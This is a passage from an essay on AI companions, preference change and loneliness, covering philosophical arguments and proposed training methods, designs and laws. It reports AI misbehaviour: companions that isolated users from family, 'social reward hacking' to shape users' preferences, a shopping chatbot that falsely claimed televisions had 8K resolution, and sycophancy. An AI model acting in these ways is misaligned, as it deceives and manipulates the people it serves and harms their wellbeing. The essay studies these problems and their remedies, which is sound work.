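Elster thought that a preference's history affects how much weight it deserves. If the widow's friends are dying or moving away, her preference may be sour grapes. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what is possible. A widow who sees that she will spend many evenings alone, and sets out to enjoy them, may end up with the same preference by a process that is much easier to respect.

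In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of online essays, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. On this account, legitimacy depends mainly on how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or reverse it. Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening. Another joins a jazz-worshipping cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure. The third watches whatever a recommendation system offers and becomes obsessed within weeks. Ammann considers this last change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

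The widow is most like the third. She didn't set out to change, and the company gained from it, but she could have stopped. Whether the change was legitimate therefore depends largely on what her companion did. Some of the companions in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* claimed that only they could truly understand the user, and that family or friends wouldn't understand or didn't deserve the user's confidences. If the widow's companion talked like that, it turned her against the people who might have helped her reconsider. If it only listened well, its influence is much less objectionable. If she has thought it over and lost interest in the bridge club, a companion that kept sending her back would be preventing a legitimate change.

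This test seems to me the most useful for adults, but it doesn't work for the teenager, because at eleven he could barely direct anything. Nobody directs their own upbringing, though. Parents shape what their children want long before the children can agree to it, and if that made the resulting preferences illegitimate, nearly all of ours would be. To say that an AI gave him a bad upbringing, we need some view of what a good one should provide.

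In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry part of southern India who had no reliable clean water and felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see it as unjust. Their earlier acceptance did not show that they had enough. Nussbaum lists capabilities that every society should secure for its members, among them affiliation, which includes being able to live with other people and imagine their situation.

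Nussbaum is concerned with what people are able to do. Someone with plenty of food may choose to fast, and a widow whose friends are willing to see her may choose to stay in. But Nussbaum makes an exception for children, who may have to do certain things, such as go to school, to become capable adults. By this standard, the widow's change may be acceptable while the teenager's isn't, even though both are equally content.

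### The defence of friction

Friction is the social psychologist Anat Perry's answer to what the teenager is missing. She wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in Science on the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. People who ask others for advice often meet disapproval or an argument. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she told Scientific American for *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. She thinks that the less friction people get, the less they know about how to deal with one another. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) raises a similar concern, that frictionless relationships could make people worse at compromise and at accepting that others differ from them.

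One could go further and argue that effort and disagreement are part of what makes a relationship valuable, apart from anything they teach. A friend who stays after a bad quarrel shows that she thinks the friendship is worth some trouble, which an app can't show if it will respond no matter what the user does.

The claim about learning is plausible but has little direct support. The apologies that Cheng and colleagues counted came after a single conversation. To find out whether years of agreeable company leave people worse at handling conflict, researchers would have to follow children as they grow up.

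The criticism in those experiments also came from an AI, so friction doesn't have to come from people. According to *Large Language Lovers* (2026), users saw companions that expressed differing opinions as having more agency. Perry's argument therefore counts against flattering companions more than against companions in general. But disagreement from an AI is easier to escape than disagreement from a person. Some of the same users shaped their companions' personalities with written instructions, and people who can change a trait they dislike don't need to learn to tolerate it.

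### Bad company and paternalism

A lot of friction only does harm. When Lylagrace M.'s friends laughed at her account of being hurt at home, she learned to stop telling them things. A man whose wife mocks his stammer has more friction in his marriage than most people, and he mainly learns to keep quiet. RealClearBooks' *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem* (2025), an excerpt from an essay by the psychologist Paul Bloom, describes a paper in which he and three colleagues argued that AI might in some ways be better company than many real people. For someone who has met mostly contempt, preferring an AI could be an accurate judgement.

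The argument about adaptive preferences can also count in the companion's favour. Perhaps the widow's friends had talked over her for decades, and because she had no others, she had stopped minding and persuaded herself that their company was good. Her old preference for them would then be the adaptive one, and the companion may have shown her what it was like to speak without being interrupted.

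Another question is who gets to decide which relationships are real. American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a disorder until 1973, and many people sincerely believed that gay couples were missing out on real relationships. A widow whose daughter tells her to see some real people could fairly reply that she has 74 years of experience with them.

The comparison is limited, because gay couples love each other back. Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that AI companions promise intimacy while ruling out a genuinely reciprocal relationship. That objection would apply however conventional such relationships became, because it concerns what the companion can give. One can also think that the widow's evenings are poorer than they were and that nobody has the right to interfere. Paternalism, in Parfit's sense, means forcing people to act in their own interests, and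 a judgement about someone's life doesn't force her to do anything.

### Being cared for and feeling cared for

Suppose the companion makes the widow feel as cared for as any friend did. Whether she has lost anything depends on whether being cared for matters apart from the feeling. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like, including loving someone and being loved in return. They float in a tank and believe it is all happening. Nozick thinks most of us would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things and be loved, not just feel as if we were doing things and being loved. In a later version, he adds a man whose children seem to love him but secretly detest him. Few people would want this man's life, even though he never finds out.

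Nozick's qualifications fit the three cases well. He doesn't object to using the machine for a while if it changes someone in a way that helps in real life, which is roughly what the shy man did. He also sets aside people whose alternative is dreadful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* agrees that plugging in seems reasonable for someone with chronic pain or depression, and a widow with nobody left to phone might belong in the same group. The teenager comes closest to spending a whole life in the machine.

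But the widow knows she is talking to software, whereas people in the machine forget they plugged in. She isn't deceived unless she has come to believe that the companion loves her. She may say that she knows nobody is there and doesn't mind. Nozick would reply that contact with reality matters whether or not she wants it, but that is another claim about what is objectively good for people, and she is free to reject it.

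Public opinion doesn't settle the matter either. In two studies that the encyclopedia cites, 84% and 71% of people refused to enter the machine. However, about a third of the refusers in the first study had ignored the terms of the example, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Felipe De Brigard instead told people that they were already in the machine and could leave. About half of those who were told nothing about their real lives chose to stay. When Dan Weijers asked people to choose for a stranger and removed the pull of the familiar life, the share choosing reality was 40 percentage points lower than in Nozick's version. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine*, disputes the conclusion that our intuitions do not undermine the view that only experiences matter.

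However we interpret those studies, they suggest that people favour the kind of life they already have. Someone who grew up with close friends will tend to find the widow's evenings sad, while the teenager might find a life full of friends exhausting.

Nozick deliberately leaves a more practical difference out of his example. A friend who cares about the widow will notice when she stops answering the phone and drive her to the hospital. So even someone who thinks only feelings matter has a reason to hope she keeps a friend or two.

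### What each side has to concede

Those who think human relationships are good for people regardless of what they want must accept that many actual relationships aren't, and that the widow may be making a reasonable choice. She knows what friendship is like. If her companion hasn't deceived or manipulated her and her friends would still welcome her, the only remaining objection is that she has chosen differently from most people.

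The teenager is a harder case for those who think a person's own preferences are the only standard. They have no grounds to criticize a company that raised a generation of contented customers who wanted only its product. If they accept that result, they must also accept a cult that recruits children and keeps them happy. They could instead add a condition, such as a fair process or a chance to try something else, but then they would be admitting that satisfaction isn't their only standard.

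Neither side has to decide what the teenager should want in the end. If he spends a few years with close friends and finds them disappointing, he can go back to the AI at 25. But learning to make close friends at that age will probably be harder if he has never had one, though the shy man managed it.

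## Proposed training methods, designs and rules

Companies will train their next AI companions long before anyone settles what users should want. Researchers have proposed several ways to improve that training, some to address inflated first ratings and others to address drifting preferences.

### Asking for the rating later

In ordinary approval training, people rate advice before they know how it turned out. Their rating depends on what they expect to happen, so a model can raise it by making them too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests a remedy in which raters see the outcome before they rate the advice. Because real outcomes take time, a language model simulates them.

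Liang and colleagues' main example was a shopping assistant. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which televisions have it. The researchers trained one version of a small Llama model on ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation, and another on ratings they gave after a simulated purchase had shown whether the product met their need. Then 200 real people tried one version or the other.

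| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A chatbot can be trained on ratings that people give after seeing a simulated outcome of its advice, instead of immediately. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve it by lying. People liked a chatbot trained this way and one trained on immediate ratings about equally until they found out what they had bought. In one test, the model trained on immediate ratings said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the other model correctly said that none of the three on offer had it.

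This is good evidence that later ratings can correct inflated first ones, at least in shopping. But the customer wants 8K resolution both before and after the purchase, and the method's mathematics also treats preferences as fixed. The method would fail for Sam, the invented companion user, because once he is attached he rates those evenings highly. Simulating the outcome wouldn't help either, because the developer would have to build in an assumption about how a year with the companion changes someone, which is what they need to find out.

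Real follow-up ratings are possible too. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation, then prompts them again when it detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation arriving by email. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave 71 pairs of ratings. When their trust in the advice changed, it usually fell, often because they had checked the advice. A study this small shows little more than that the method is workable. The method also needs an event, such as an email, to trigger the second rating, and a lapsing friendship doesn't produce one.

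*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies should offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being. It gives the example of a hypothetical user who keeps asking whether someone's mixed romantic signals mean anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay the user from looking honestly at the relationship.

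The proposals include three kinds of training signal. The easiest to obtain is a score for single replies, based on qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user live with an ambiguity instead of explaining it away. A harder method is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The hardest is to compare whole histories and favour those that ended with less regret. The easier signals need checking against real outcomes, and the harder ones need users who agree to answer questions for weeks or months.

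However, a delayed signal doesn't necessarily measure well-being. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes experiments on Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The delayed outcome is the predicted probability that the user will return. The developers combine it with signals related to welfare, which limit how the chatbot can bring people back. Rewarding return may be sensible, since someone who gives up on support gets nothing from it. But users who are attached to the chatbot also return, so a high probability of return doesn't show that the chatbot is helping them.

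### Penalizing predicted changes

A company could instead predict how a system will change its users before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worked out a way to do this for systems that choose what people see online. They train a model on records of what users were shown and what they picked. The model infers the users' preferences and predicts how a new recommendation system would shift them. They then train the new system to maximize

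score = *E*(now) + *E*(start) + *E*(natural)

Each *E* measures how engaging the user's choices are, judged by one of three sets of preferences: the user's current preferences, their initial ones, and the ones they would have developed naturally. "Naturally" means with a system that recommends things at random, which is the closest available approximation to having no system.

They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up.

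| Engagement judged by | Ordinary long-term training | Training with the two extra terms |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary system did well only when judged by the preferences users had after it changed them. The extra terms reduced current engagement by about 30%, but the recommendations also suited the preferences users started with.

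These figures come from training with full knowledge of how the simulated users change. A real company would have to rely on the learned model, which estimated the ordinary system's scores at 1.28 by starting preferences and 2.05 by natural ones, when both were negative. The learned model still ranked the two systems correctly.

We can apply the formula to Sam's ratings over ten days. If he starts out sociable and rates being drawn in at 4, pointing him towards his friends every day scores 180 and drawing him in scores 147, so the method protects him. If the companion's charm raises that first rating to 8, drawing him in scores higher, 231 to 180. It also scores higher, 183 to 132, if he was already attached when he installed the app, because his starting preferences then count in its favour. The penalty works against drift, but it doesn't correct for an inflated first rating or an attachment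 the user already has.

The random baseline is also hard to apply to companions, because a recommender can show videos at random but a chatbot that replied at random would be useless. A developer could use an ordinary assistant as the baseline, but people confide in ordinary assistants too.

### Removing the gain from changing someone

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes calculating the reward so that a system gains nothing by changing people's preferences, rather than penalizing the change.

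In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short path, next to a river. A robot trained in the usual way pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues score every plan as if the person were still standing there, whatever the robot does. Pushing then gains nothing, so the robot takes the long path.

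For a companion, this works much like natural shifts reward, which protects sociable Sam unless his first rating is inflated.

In the ice cream example, if the person falls into the river by accident, the robot takes the short path. It has no reason to push anyone in, but no reason to help anyone out either. Similarly, a companion that judged each plan by Sam's present preferences would keep encouraging his attachment if he had become attached for some other reason.

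A system can still change people's preferences after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. It slowed but didn't stop the drift in readers' interests, and it didn't make the recommendations noticeably less accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw.

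The method is therefore safe only for stable preferences, meaning those that don't change unless someone deliberately tries to change them. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but not when it is knocked about. People's choice of confidant may not be that stable, since it shifted in the 28-day trial with OpenAI even though nobody had designed the chatbot to shift it.

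The method is also hard to apply in practice. A developer has to diagram what causes what in a user's life and estimate preferences the user never had. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure the effects the method needs, so the developer has to simulate them or make further assumptions.

### Governing the relationship

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* argues for judging an AI system by how it behaves within a relationship that is changing its user. It warns of "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions for a short-term reward, such as a longer conversation or a better rating, and harms the user's long-term well-being. This includes flattery that raises a rating, as well as closeness that changes the person giving it.

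The essay sets out three dilemmas. A companion can give users what they want now or challenge them for their later benefit. It can help with decisions, but this may make the decisions less the user's own. And it can relieve loneliness while making human company seem like too much trouble. The essay connects these dilemmas to three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness.

The needs can conflict, and the essay doesn't say how to weigh them. Suppose a companion writes a man's letter of apology to his sister. The two make up, which serves his need for relatedness, but he is no better at apologizing. The essay suggests adding some friction in such cases, and building tools that show users patterns in the relationship they wouldn't endorse if they noticed them. These are research ideas that a developer couldn't yet use to train a model.

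Kanwal and Tran's approach, Constructive Alignment, comes closer to something a developer could use. A system tries to improve the user's well-being, but the way the user's preferences change over time must meet five constraints. All five have gaps when applied to companions.

| Constraint | What it requires | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Don't set a person's immediate wants against their goals, identity and values | A teenager whose wants and values all favour the AI |
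| Reflective endorsement | Leave the person with little to regret at the end | Attached Sam, who regrets nothing |
| Bounded influence | Keep preferences near where a baseline system would have left them | Large changes that cancel out on average |
| Epistemic integrity | Don't worsen factual errors that shape preferences | Changes that involve no factual error |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep options open when unsure what the person wants | A system that is sure and wrong |

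Bounded influence has this gap because its formula compares a person's expected preferences under the two systems. Suppose a woman's taste for human company is 5 out of 10 and would stay there with the baseline. If a companion is equally likely to raise it to 8 or lower it to 2, the expected value is still 5, so the formula gives an influence of zero. A developer could fix this by comparing the whole range of possible outcomes.

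Epistemic integrity looks like the easiest constraint to apply now. Shi and colleagues found that people expected strangers to be much more judgmental than they were, so a companion that agrees when a user says nobody else would understand would often be reinforcing a mistake. Developers can test for this with scripted conversations. The constraint would protect people's beliefs about each other, which seem to change more readily than their values.

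Kanwal and Tran report no experiment and don't specify the baseline or the size of each limit. They also acknowledge that a system can't observe preferences directly. It has to infer them from behaviour, which the companion is influencing.

### Changing the product

Companies can change their products faster than they can develop new training methods. The simplest change is to make companions less relationship-seeking by default. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that users might lose little, though a company that made the change alone could lose customers.

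Companies could also let users choose the AI's role. Anderson and colleagues propose three: a concierge that does what the user asks, a collaborator that works through problems with the user, and a coach that challenges the user. The coach would have to explain its objections briefly, and the user could overrule it or change the role at any time.

Letting users choose the AI's role answers much of the worry about paternalism, but it also limits the protection, since many people prefer a sycophantic AI. Users who chose a coach could also dismiss it on the evening they most needed it. A change of role could take effect the next morning, which would leave the decision with users but keep them from acting immediately on a late-night mood.

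Anderson and colleagues doubt that settings alone are enough. They expect that if a company has trained the underlying model for approval, that training will keep undermining the coach.

A companion can also encourage people to see each other. Linthicum and the other organizers of the Stanford workshop report wide support there for treating companions as practice for human relationships, though participants disagreed about how much emotional intimacy to allow and when protecting adults becomes paternalism. Encouragement could plausibly help, because talking with a stranger for five minutes made people noticeably more willing to confide in one again. But those people had an actual conversation, whereas a user can easily dismiss a message saying "why not call a friend?" That message is also bad advice for someone whose friends mock him. A company could test its prompts by showing them to a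 random half of its users and asking both halves whom they had talked to that week.

Practice usually ends, but a companion has no natural stopping point. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who realized with alarm that the chatbot might cease to exist without them, and who then couldn't face talking to it. They point out that some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, had a gentler ending, in which a pet that was well looked after grew up, found a partner and moved out. A companion could end the relationship in a similar way once a shy man had made some friends, though a company that depends on subscriptions has an obvious reason not to build one that does.

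### Developers' guidelines and the law

Some developers have written rules about dependence. Since October 2025, the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to model behavior, has told the company's models to respect users' ties to other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. It also says that if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give that support and help them find other sources of it.

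Claude's constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. That is a reasonable test for someone who uses Claude to write code, but Sam would also pass it after becoming attached. Guidelines also describe what a company intends, and models often fall short of that, as Claude has by being sycophantic in conversations about relationships.

Legislators have mostly relied on reminders. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which encourage people to keep using the chatbot, but legislators removed that restriction. New York requires regular reminders to adults as well as minors that the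 companion isn't human.

Draft measures that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 barred providers of human-like AI services from designing them to replace social contact or induce dependence. The draft also required providers to assess how dependent users were, let them leave easily and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

Time limits may help someone who talks to a chatbot until dawn, but most people in the 28-day trial would probably never have seen a reminder.

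### What the user would otherwise have wanted

Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing how people fare with a companion to how they would have fared without it and how they would have fared with a more responsibly designed one. Nobody can observe either alternative for a person who has the companion, so some proposals use substitutes, such as random recommendations, the user's starting preferences or an unspecified baseline system. Others, such as later ratings and break reminders, involve no such comparison.

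A company could estimate a companion feature's average effect on users' preferences by giving it to a random half of new users now and the rest a year later. Suppose that just before the second group gets the feature, 40% of the first group and 30% of the second would rather confide in an AI than a friend. The feature has then changed the choice of at least one in ten users who had it. The company still wouldn't know which ones, or whether, for example, it had turned 15% towards AI and 5% away from it.

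The people who wait also have to go without a companion, and many would use ChatGPT instead. Even those who didn't would have friends who use companions, and these friends might lose patience with them more quickly.
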